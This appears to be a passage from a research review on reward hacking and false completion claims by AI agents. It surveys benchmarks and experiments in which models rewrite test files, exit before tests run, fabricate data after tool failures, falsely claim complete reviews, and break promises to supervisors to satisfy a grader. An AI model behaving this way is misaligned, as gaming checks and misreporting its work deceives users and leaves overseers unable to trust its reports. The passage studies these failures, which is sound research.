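The examples may also have taught a particular trick. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checking file, whereas the smaller model that discovered cheating on its own always changed the target number. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model cheated there by copying expected values from the visible tests, which the puzzle training had not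 taught it to do.

A harmless habit has reached commercial models by a similar route. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used those answers to fine-tune new models, which picked up the habit. An unsupported claim that "all tests pass" could spread in the same way if the filter between model generations never checks the claim against the log.

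### Hints and documents about hacking

A model can also learn about a hack by reading a description of it. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model this knowledge before training on coding tasks, either by describing the hacks in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents that described them, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

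Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated this with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their setup included three hacks, one of which ends the program with a success code before the tests run. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most training settings.

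In the document version, Golechha and colleagues trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents and did not mention hacks in the prompts. Before reinforcement learning, these models hacked very rarely, and the same models without the documents never did. The researchers had to encourage exploration by sampling more attempts per prompt and loosening a limit on how far one update can raise an answer's probability. Both Olmo models then learned to hack reliably, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

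In EleutherAI's experiment, GPT-OSS readily picked up hacking from worked examples, so for this family examples may be better than descriptions at starting the behavior. However, the Olmo models had an advantage in the document test because, unlike the GPT-OSS models, they started from versions that had not yet been through the usual later training.

Training on documents can change a model's behaviour even when they contain no instructions for hacking. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic models on texts about a fictional Claude that often games its rewards. In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking on office-style tasks rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Training on documents about a Claude that never does this lowered the rate to 3.5%.

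They also measured a much rarer behaviour, overwriting the function that tests the model's code. Attempts rose from 0.02% to 0.09% after the first set of documents. In 100,000 tries at a task, that would be 90 attempts instead of 20, so the behaviour would appear either way. But only the model that had read about the hacking Claude ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. Failed attempts earn no reward, so training would not reinforce them. More realistic later training brought the overwriting back to about zero. In a small additional experiment, however, models that had read these documents reasoned more about reward after training in a hackable environment, even though intermediate training had hidden the difference.

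A prompt can also encourage a behavior by forbidding it. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden reward was for the word "silver". When the prompt told the 1B model not to write about metals, its use of the word began rising sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. In a 3B model, the rise began at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. Mentioning metals probably made related words, including "silver", more likely. These are tiny models, and larger ones probably handle negative instructions better.

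### A habit carried by honest answers

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* showed that training on other tasks can raise q for a behaviour that never earned a reward. Even training on honest answers can raise it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, GPT-4o-mini attempted coding problems that each included one incorrect test. Under a prompt that allowed special cases, it cheated in 28% of attempts. The researchers kept 146 honest solutions and trained the model to imitate them, and it then cheated more.

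When the researchers kept that prompt in the training examples, cheating fell, so the increase depended on leaving it out. They think the increase came from the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. In half of the examples the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected 20 instead of 0, considered adding a workaround, and then wrote the correct function. Training on that example teaches the model to consider the workaround as well as to write correct code.

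The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because the researchers hadn't trained a model on the answers without the reasoning. The result also depended on the starting model, since the same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often. The researchers say their setup is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack rewards.

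They also used imitation, not reinforcement learning. But GRPO, as DeepSeek ran it, gives one score to the whole answer. It would therefore reinforce such reasoning along with the honest code that follows, which could make bluffing more likely even if no bluff is ever rewarded.

### A false "done" needs little exploration

Most of this evidence concerns tricks that a model has to find, such as a way to end the tests early. A false completion claim is much easier to find, because the model only has to write in a failed episode what it normally writes in a successful one. Commit messages, closed bug reports and customer-service emails often say that something is fixed, and probably less often that someone gave up. Developers then show the model successful episodes that end with the same kind of report.

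Some of the false statements described in earlier sections were already common before training rewarded them. One of Liang and colleagues' chatbots claimed product features that had not been specified about a fifth of the time, so a group of eight attempts would contain at least one such claim about 85% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov's code model called about a third of buggy functions correct, so a group of eight attempts would contain at least one bluff about 96% of the time. Training in both studies could therefore start reinforcing false statements almost at once, and the outcome depended on whether those statements received more reward than honest answers.

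Neither study measured how an agent reports on multi-step work. Feng and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle comes closer, since the model had to say whether it had solved the problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model did not admit about a third of its failures, so there were already false or evasive reports for training to reinforce.

More elaborate fabrications, such as a log of tests that never ran, are presumably rarer than a bare "done", and filtering examples out of the training data might delay or prevent a model's use of them. A developer can't do the same with "your refund has been processed", because the agent needs that sentence when a refund really has gone through.

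## Which kinds of task show false completion claims?

If the features described so far shape what models learn, trained models should make more false completion claims on tasks where a grader can't easily check the result, where the user can't see it, or where the agent can't do the task but gets no reward for admitting it. They should also make more on hard tasks, because bluffing has a greater advantage over honest attempts when those attempts usually fail.

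Researchers can test only indirectly whether training causes false completion claims, because they measure finished models on benchmarks or in ordinary use, not on the tasks that trained them. A habit learned in one environment can also spread to others, so rates of false claims might differ little between tasks even if training caused every false claim.

Studies also calculate the rate of false claims differently. Some divide by failed tasks, which measures how often the agent claims success after failing, and others divide by all attempts, which measures how often users get a false report. The two rates can rank tasks differently. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 100 easy tasks and 60 of 100 hard ones, and falsely reports success in 9 of the easy failures and 42 of the hard ones. It hides 90% of its failures on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones, but a user who gives it a hard task is almost five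 times as likely to get a false report.

### Customers who can check and customers who can't

Advani's customer-service data come from 9,876 runs on a public leaderboard, in which eight models handled airline, retail and telecom requests. The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs. These include false successes, honest failures and ambiguous cases, where the closing message matched the word patterns for both other groups or for neither. The last row of the table follows from the other rows.

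| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False success, share of failed runs | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failure, share of failed runs | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Ambiguous, share of failed runs | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| False success, share of all runs | 10% | 10% | 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, so the customer has to take its word that a refund or return went through. In telecom, the simulated customer can check whether the phone is fixed and tell the agent if it isn't. False success makes up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail but 3% in telecom, which matches the prediction about visible results.

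That 3% is only 15 runs, though, and telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data. Advani calls the contrast an observation, not a causal finding. Telecom requests involve troubleshooting devices, whereas many of the word patterns look for phrases about refunds, bookings and cancellations. A closing message such as "your data connection is working again" would match none of the patterns and count as ambiguous. This can't explain the whole gap, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the rate would be 21%, less than half the airline rate.

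The labels also cover only the final message. Suppose an agent claims that the phone works, learns from the customer that it doesn't, and then transfers the customer to a person. That run counts as an honest failure despite the earlier false claim. So the customer's check may catch false claims without making the agent less likely to make them.

The eight models differed a great deal. GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%, while the two Anthropic models did so in about 30–35%. These differences could arise because developers train in different environments, or because the models differ in how well they notice their own mistakes.

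Counting false claims only in failed runs misses those made in runs that pass. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that 27–78% of runs that passed the state check on the same family of benchmarks broke a required procedure, for example by skipping policy checks or fabricating communications. An agent that changes the right booking but invents a confirmation from the customer has still made a false claim about its work.

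### The surprise on easy tasks

On the simulated personal apps, agents recorded a status instead of writing a closing message, so Advani's labels don't depend on word patterns. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status.

This figure isn't comparable with the customer-service ones because the four models are much older (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) and the figure covers only the two agent programs whose agents sometimes recorded failure. Agents in the other two programs recorded success 2,602 times and never recorded failure, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The figure also leaves out 1,042 runs under the two included programs that stopped without recording a status. If all of these were failures, the share of failures reported as successes would be about 49%.

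Within this data set, false claims made up a larger share of failures on easier tasks. The share was 88.2% at the lowest of three difficulty levels, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the highest. We might expect the reverse if hard tasks make bluffing more attractive.

These figures are shares of failures, which is part of the answer. Agents probably fail hard tasks more often, so hard tasks could still produce more false claims in total, as in the example of the 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. The bluffing rule also doesn't predict much about an agent that has already failed, since honest work is no longer an option.

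The kind of failure probably matters too. An agent that fails a hard task has often met errors that give it a reason to report failure. On an easy task, a failing agent may have misread the request and seen nothing go wrong, so its claim of success is more likely to be an honest mistake. The lengths of the runs fit this. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 51 calls, and those that admitted failure averaged 34. An agent that falsely claims success after 51 calls looks more like the bluffer that the theory describes, though confirming this would require reading its log.

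The share of failures with false claims also varied by app. It was 94.5% on Spotify tasks and 91.9% on tasks in the note-taking app SimpleNote, but 65.2% on Amazon tasks. Advani points out that Amazon tasks require actions such as placing an order, where failure is harder to hide, while the Spotify and SimpleNote tasks mostly involve reading. A failed order probably also gives the agent an error message, so the Amazon agents may have had evidence of failure more often.

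Many of the false claims seem to have had little basis. In the logs, the best predictors of false success were strings of calls that only looked things up, followed by a report of completion. Repeated attempts to place the same order predicted honest failure. An agent that was asked to change something but only looked things up has no grounds for claiming success, so its claim is fabricated.

### Reviews that take hours to check

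Smyth and colleagues built their benchmark, OverclaimBench, from tasks where nobody can quickly check whether an agent has read every file. Each of its five tasks asks for a one-page brief on a set of files, ranging from 100 short code files to 519 documents. The tasks are a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure setup, a decision on whether to release payment software, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan of work drawn from a software team's backlog.

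Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them, at least one file never reached the agent's context. In 52.8% of these 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading by their count.

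In the clearest example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proof files and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports mislead more subtly, by omission. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but left out that it had never opened 85 of them, so a reader would probably assume it had opened them all.

Misleading rates ranged from 59.0% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Opus's misleading reports made explicit false claims. Grok 4.6 made such claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but in another 65.9% it did not disclose that the review was incomplete. A benchmark that counted only explicit false claims would rank Grok far ahead of Opus, although Grok's reports misled more often.

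To test whether this affects the quality of the review, the researchers planted one to four serious defects in each set of files, such as a fraud-detection alarm whose response had been switched off.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
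| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, but their users knew that defects might remain. Many of those admissions came from the proof task, where defects were also harder to find, so the higher rate doesn't mean that honest agents were worse reviewers.

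Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and none of these can count as an overclaim under the benchmark's lenient criterion. In a further test, a model received a single proof with a faulty step. When a run approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The faulty step was the only one without a justification, yet these runs reported that every step was justified. The model had the whole file in its context and still claimed checks it hadn't done, so the benchmark's rates probably understate overclaiming.

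These results fit the prediction that false claims are common where checking is tedious, but they don't test it, because all five tasks are tedious to check. The researchers also designed the tasks to produce false claims, after finding that simpler sets of files didn't do so reliably. False claims might well be far less common in an ordinary review of ten files.

Task size doesn't predict the rate in any simple way either. Smyth and colleagues report that rates varied strongly between the five tasks, but the proof review, which has by far the most text, had a relatively high share of admissions. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

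The prompts asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review, which gave it an obvious place to admit a gap, and nothing in the task penalised an admission. Only 19.6% of the incomplete reviews contained one. So giving agents a way to admit incomplete work without penalty isn't enough by itself, although we don't know whether these models were ever rewarded for such admissions in training.

The researchers also ran six of the models with instructions either to work alone or to use subagents, which are extra copies that an agent launches to share the work. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the share of all runs that produced a misleading review fell from about 46% to 30%. Some of the remaining misleading claims may be honest mistakes by the main agent, which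 might not know that a subagent had skipped a file.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether each incomplete review contained an admission, an omission or a false claim. It judged every case eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. This shows that the judge is consistent but doesn't establish that it is right. Most disagreements were about whether a misleading report was an omission or an explicit false claim.

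### Tasks that nobody could finish

A stricter test of whether agents admit failure gives them tasks with no legitimate way to succeed. According to Smyth and colleagues, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* did this with broken tools, missing files and decoy sources, and found that agents hid the obstacle and reported success.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on each of 33 research tasks, with three tasks for each of 11 kinds of trap. Human annotators labelled a run a "fail" if it involved explicit misconduct and "flawed" if the work was poor but not dishonest. Of the 231 runs, 34.2% were either fails or flawed, but only 36 (15.6%) were fails. The fail rate is the closer measure of false reporting, though it also includes runs in which an agent drew a bad causal conclusion without misdescribing its work.

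The problems were very unevenly spread. Each kind of trap accounts for 21 runs.

| Trap | Fail | Fail or flawed |
|---|---|---|
| A required tool or method is unavailable | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| The data are missing | 33.3% | 80.9% |
| The source leaves out steps of a procedure | 23.8% | 61.9% |
| The data show correlation but not cause | 19.0% | 52.3% |
| The agent could tune its model on the test data | 0% | 0% |
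| The agent could report only its favourable measures | 0% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues say that admitting failure is the only correct response in every task, but that seems doubtful for the two tasks where no model fell for the trap. In one of them, the agent trains a classifier and compares its accuracy with a published 70%, so it can honestly report whatever accuracy it gets. False reports clustered in the tasks with missing data, where an honest agent would have had no result to hand in, as the prediction about honest exits implies. The researchers instead suggest that models have learned well-known rules, such as not tuning on test data, but haven't learned to stop when evidence is missing.

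In two tasks, models fabricated results they had no way to obtain. One missing-data task supplied a file of machine-sensor readings that contained only column names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, named four machines that weren't in the file and drew up a maintenance schedule. In the other task, the agent had to call an outside service but had no access key. Qwen3.5 wrote the service's reply itself, with an invented message ID, and analysed it as if it were real.

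How often agents hid invented data depended heavily on the prompt. The standard prompt forbade them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Over 63 runs on the missing-data tasks, agents hid invented data in 20.6% of cases with those instructions and in 3.2% without them. Agents invented data in over half of the runs in both conditions, but without the instructions they nearly always disclosed it. The paper states that every model invented data in all three missing-data tasks, which contradicts its own count of 36 runs out of 63.

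Models also differed here, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 failing one of 33 tasks and Kimi 2.5 Pro failing 12. Each trap had three tasks and there is no measure of annotator agreement, so the ranking of the traps is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### What happens in real use

Benchmarks of this kind contain tasks chosen for being long, hard or impossible. Ordinary work is more mixed, and the user is often watching. Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 20,574 real coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment. False reports were therefore a common kind of misalignment, but this figure doesn't show what share of sessions contained one.

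Researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 8,600 real coding sessions and found that in about 2% of them, an agent badly oversold its work, meaning that the false claim was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent recorded a dozen specific choices that the user had never made and saved them as instructions for other agents.

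That 2% is a share of all sessions, so it is better compared with the 10% of all airline runs that ended in false success than with the 45% for airline requests, which is a share of failures. The remaining gap is about fivefold, but the 2% leaves out milder cases. It probably also misses many omissions, because a judge has to go through the whole session to notice that an agent never ran a check.

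In that one session, a tool was broken and the agent couldn't complete its task. Researchers create the same conditions on purpose in impossible tasks. This is some reason to think that the benchmarks exaggerate how often agents make false claims but don't misrepresent what those claims are like.

According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic includes a score for "false completion claims" in its system cards (reports on a model's abilities and safety) for the Claude 5 models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

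Such scores may not carry over to unusual tasks. Ryan Greenblatt writes in his essay for Redwood Research that a reader of the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would expect very well-aligned models, but he found them frequently misaligned in practice. He attributes this partly to his unusual way of using them and partly to Anthropic tuning its models to the measures it has.

### Hard, open-ended work

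Greenblatt's essay also gives the most detailed account of when agents oversell their work. He saw this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, fell outside routine software engineering, or couldn't easily be checked by a program. He expects people who work closely with an agent on typical coding tasks to see much less of it, which is consistent with the lower rates in real sessions.

Agents tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, where it wasn't obvious whether the work was done. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to an asynchronous design, in which its parts can be interrupted while they wait. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they checked had changed. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility, although Greenblatt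 had asked it to change how the program worked. Ma and colleagues saw the same thing in the component libraries that passed every test but were never used.

When Greenblatt asked agents directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically said at once that they hadn't. The false impression came from what they had volunteered. In another case, a setup script failed with error messages, and the agent reported only that the task was done. When he later asked about the faulty machines, the agent knew that the script had failed, so its earlier claim was a fabrication rather than a mistake.

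How long an agent had worked also mattered. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of its 200,000-token context. Opus 4.6, which has a 1-million-token context, began to do this at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* predicts that agents will admit failure less often the longer they have worked, which fits these observations. But they could also reflect a simpler habit of finishing before the context runs out, perhaps because early training setups failed any attempt that overran. Greenblatt suggests something similar.

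Cheating was most common when a task was very hard, no program could grade it cleanly, and cheating resembled something the agent legitimately had to do. For example, an agent building a full attack on a computer system may reasonably simulate some stages while it works on others. Greenblatt found that agents sometimes presented mostly simulated results as complete successes. On some sets of similar tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Smyth and colleagues note that METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, also found more cheating on its hardest tasks.

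This is compatible with Advani's result on easy tasks, though the two look like opposites. Greenblatt describes how often a hard task ends in a misleading report, while Advani's figures cover only runs that failed. Even Advani's hardest tasks took around 50 calls, while Greenblatt's agents worked on their own through hundreds of thousands of tokens. "Hard" also means different things in the two settings. A task can be hard to do but easy to check, like a difficult bug with a good test suite, and the theory predicts few false claims there because a check would reveal the failure. Greenblatt's worst cases were both hard to do and hard to check.

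### The rates side by side

The table brings these measurements together. Its rates have different denominators, so only airline, retail and telecom support direct comparison.

| Kind of task | Feature | Rate | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail requests | Customer can't see the records | False success in 45% and 47% of failed runs | Labels rest on word patterns; some claims are honest mistakes |
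| Telecom support | Customer can check the result | False success in 3% of failed runs | One domain, 15 cases; customers may have corrected earlier claims |
| Simulated personal apps | Agent sets its own status | False success in 75.8% of failed runs with a status | Old models; runs without a status left out |
| Large file reviews | User would have to read the log | 52.8% of incomplete reviews claimed to be complete; 27.5% hid the gap | Researchers shaped the tasks to produce the behaviour |
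| Research tasks with missing data | No honest way to finish | Invented data hidden in 20.6% of runs | Prompt forbade reporting failure; 3.2% without that instruction |
| Real coding sessions | Mixed; user often present | Severe overselling in about 2% of sessions | Milder cases and many omissions left out |
| Very hard, open-ended projects | No program can grade them | Cheating in over half of attempts on some tasks | One user's estimate; not all cheating involves a false report |

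The table lists features of the tasks researchers used to test the models. Developers don't publish their training environments, so it is unknown whether those had the same features. An outsider can see that a model overclaims in file reviews but can't find out whether it trained on file reviews, what graded them, or whether admitting a gap lowered its reward.

A developer could make that comparison by sorting its own environments according to whether the grader sees the log, whether a simulated user can check the result and whether admitting unfinished work earns reward, then measuring false claims on new tasks of each type. If the training environments matter, two models that differ only in how their file reviews were graded should differ more in their reports on file reviews than in their reports on refunds or bug fixes. None of the studies here had access to such a pair of models.

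## Does training cause these claims, or do prompts, tools and limited ability?

Suppose a refund agent calls the payment tool, gets nothing usable back, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. Training may have rewarded it for such messages. But its prompt may have lacked instructions for tool failures, the tool may have returned a success code even though it failed, or the model may have been too weak to notice a problem.

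Training, prompts, tools and limited ability can combine to cause false claims. If a better prompt stops the claims, training may still have produced them, because an instruction can suppress a learned habit. To measure the effect of each cause, researchers have to vary it while holding the others fixed.

### Tools that hide their failures

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested one model, Google's gemini-2.5-flash, and varied the tool's reply. Each of their 1,024 questions asked for a value that only a fictional company system could supply, such as an account balance. The setup forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned an unusable reply. A larger Gemini model then labelled the answers. An answer counted as dishonest if it presented a value that the reply didn't support, or if it declined for an invented reason, such as a nonexistent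 policy. The main results cover the 688 questions that the tool was meant to answer.

When prompted to base its answer on the tool's reply, the model gave dishonest answers 14.1% of the time. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure.

| Tool's reply | Status the tool gave | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error or timeout | error | 0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
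| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| The needed field is missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

The 14.1% rate weights eight failure types equally, so a system whose tools mostly fail with timeouts would have a much lower rate. The "dishonest" label also covers both a model that gives a customer's balance as "#Zx!!" and one that makes up $4,182.30, though only the second would fool anyone.

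*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on longer tasks with a real file system, databases and a local web server. Each of the 2,100 runs had one planned fault. In 17.3% of the runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when it denied permission. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

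Cut-off replies led to the fewest dishonest answers among the failures that tools did not report in the first study, but partial data led to the most fabrication in the second. In the first, the reply stopped before the requested value, so the model had no value to report. In the second, the remaining rows looked like a complete table. Kaynar and colleagues confirmed that the content of the reply matters by injecting a fault at the same point and changing only what it returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, compared with 19.8% for an empty result and 16.0% for an explicit denial.

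Many of these wrong answers are probably honest mistakes. If an agent receives only some of the rows and adds them up correctly, its log supports its total. Telling agents never to invent data didn't help when the data was partial (the fabrication rate went from 38% to 40%), because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. Fabrication after a permission denial is closer to bluffing, because the error is in the agent's log, and there the same instruction cut the rate from 15% to 6%.

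Agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried it three or more times. But runs where the tool returned partial data automatically fall into the low-retry group, because the call never looks like it failed. When the tool openly denied access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The difference therefore comes at least partly from the type of fault and doesn't show that retrying makes an agent more honest.

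The agents that retried most admitted failure in 82.2% of their runs. This is some evidence against the idea in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* that agents become less willing to admit failure the longer they struggle. However, these runs lasted at most 20 steps, while the essay is about agents that work for millions of tokens.

### Prompts that don't mention failure

Many developers run agents inside a framework, a software package that supplies standard prompts and connects the model to its tools. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none includes instructions for when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts, and the dishonesty rate was 24.7% with CrewAI's, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents', compared with 10.2% with a neutral prompt that didn't mention tool output. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests used a simpler procedure, so their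 rates aren't strictly comparable with the others.

The researchers then added a short instruction to their own prompt that required the model to print either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Dishonesty fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 answers improving and one getting worse. Two other instructions, which told the model to check the tool's reply but didn't give it a way to declare failure, left the rate at 4.5% and 6.5%.

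Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named state it can enter instead of answering. This fits the results of Gloaguen and colleagues, whose agents left already-fixed code alone more often when the prompt listed that as an acceptable outcome. But Sethi and colleagues' successful instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including redacted placeholders, empty results and unreadable text, so some of the improvement may have come from telling the model how to recognise the replies used in the test. Every reply in the test was unusable, so the results can't show whether the instruction would also make the model report failure when the data is good.

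The instruction also reduced dishonesty in the frameworks, though a larger share remained. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on questions held back for the final test. With the smolagents prompt, it fell from 12.1% to 5.8% on the whole set of questions.

Models can also make a required statement that is false when honesty means more work. In his essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that could stop only after printing a statement that they had finished the task and gone through a checklist. They sometimes printed it when it was false. An agent that withheld the statement had to keep working, whereas a model in the tool test can print "FAILED" and finish immediately.

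These experiments show that gemini-2.5-flash could usually report a hidden failure when the prompt asked it to, so it didn't simply lack the ability. They don't explain why it so often gave an answer when the prompt didn't ask it to report failures. A human clerk who saw "#Zx!!" in the balance field would probably say that the record was unreadable, even without a rule requiring it. The model's default behavior must come from its training in some sense, but the source could be the text it learned from before reinforcement learning rather than a flawed grader.

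### How much does ability explain?

Sethi and colleagues found that the smaller models they tested gave dishonest answers more often, and they take this as a sign that ability sets the base rate of dishonesty. Kaynar and colleagues' results complicate that interpretation. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Admitted failure or gave no result | Fabricated, share of unsuccessful runs |
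|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, fabricated in a smaller share of its unsuccessful runs than Haiku did. Ability affects how often an agent fails, but it doesn't fully determine what the agent says after failing. Different training could explain the remaining variation, but the four models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that.

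Reasoning before acting seems to help agents notice bad data. When researchers stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Some false claims may therefore come from inattention to the data rather than a lack of skill at the task.

A model's written reasoning can also help to distinguish inability from deception. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, requests beyond its abilities, and report that its reasoning frequently revealed an intention to deceive. In models without visible reasoning, they note, it can be unclear whether a false claim comes from hallucination, a tendency to please the user, or deliberate deception. They suggest that o3-mini's behaviour might be a predictable result of deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a model to reason about written safety rules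 before it answers. They propose experiments to test this hypothesis against alternatives.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

All the tool and prompt experiments used finished models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, studied a model at different stages of reinforcement learning. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

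They wanted to know how much each checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded, which they call reward-seeking. A model that serves users can be told apart from one that serves the grader only when users and the grader prefer different behaviour.

The researchers created the conflict by fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of synthetic documents. The first copy's documents described OpenAI's grader as rewarding one behaviour and the company's leadership as wanting the opposite, and the second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures which authority the model follows. Putting the same information in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might see it as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

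Early trials gave misleading results because their documents covered only one authority. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favours a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted the style. Using documents in which two authorities disagree removes the ambiguity about which one the model is trying to please.

The researchers first tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the gap between those two changed comparatively little. That gap should also have grown if later checkpoints were merely better at absorbing documents. The trend toward the grader was strong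 on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

They then tested honesty. In one scenario, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
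| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion | 24% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task completed roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. In one example that the researchers picked out, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats lying as a failure, but reasoned that an unfinished task would fail the grader's unit tests and decided to complete it. It made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user.

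The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading the documents. It already behaved as though completing the task was what counted, and the large change came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. The task, prompt and tools were the same in both conditions, so neither confusion nor inability explains the difference. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in regulatory reports.

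The documents may have changed more than beliefs about the grader. Both sets made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The honesty documents also described situations similar to the test. The checkpoints differ from the released o3, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often that model lies.

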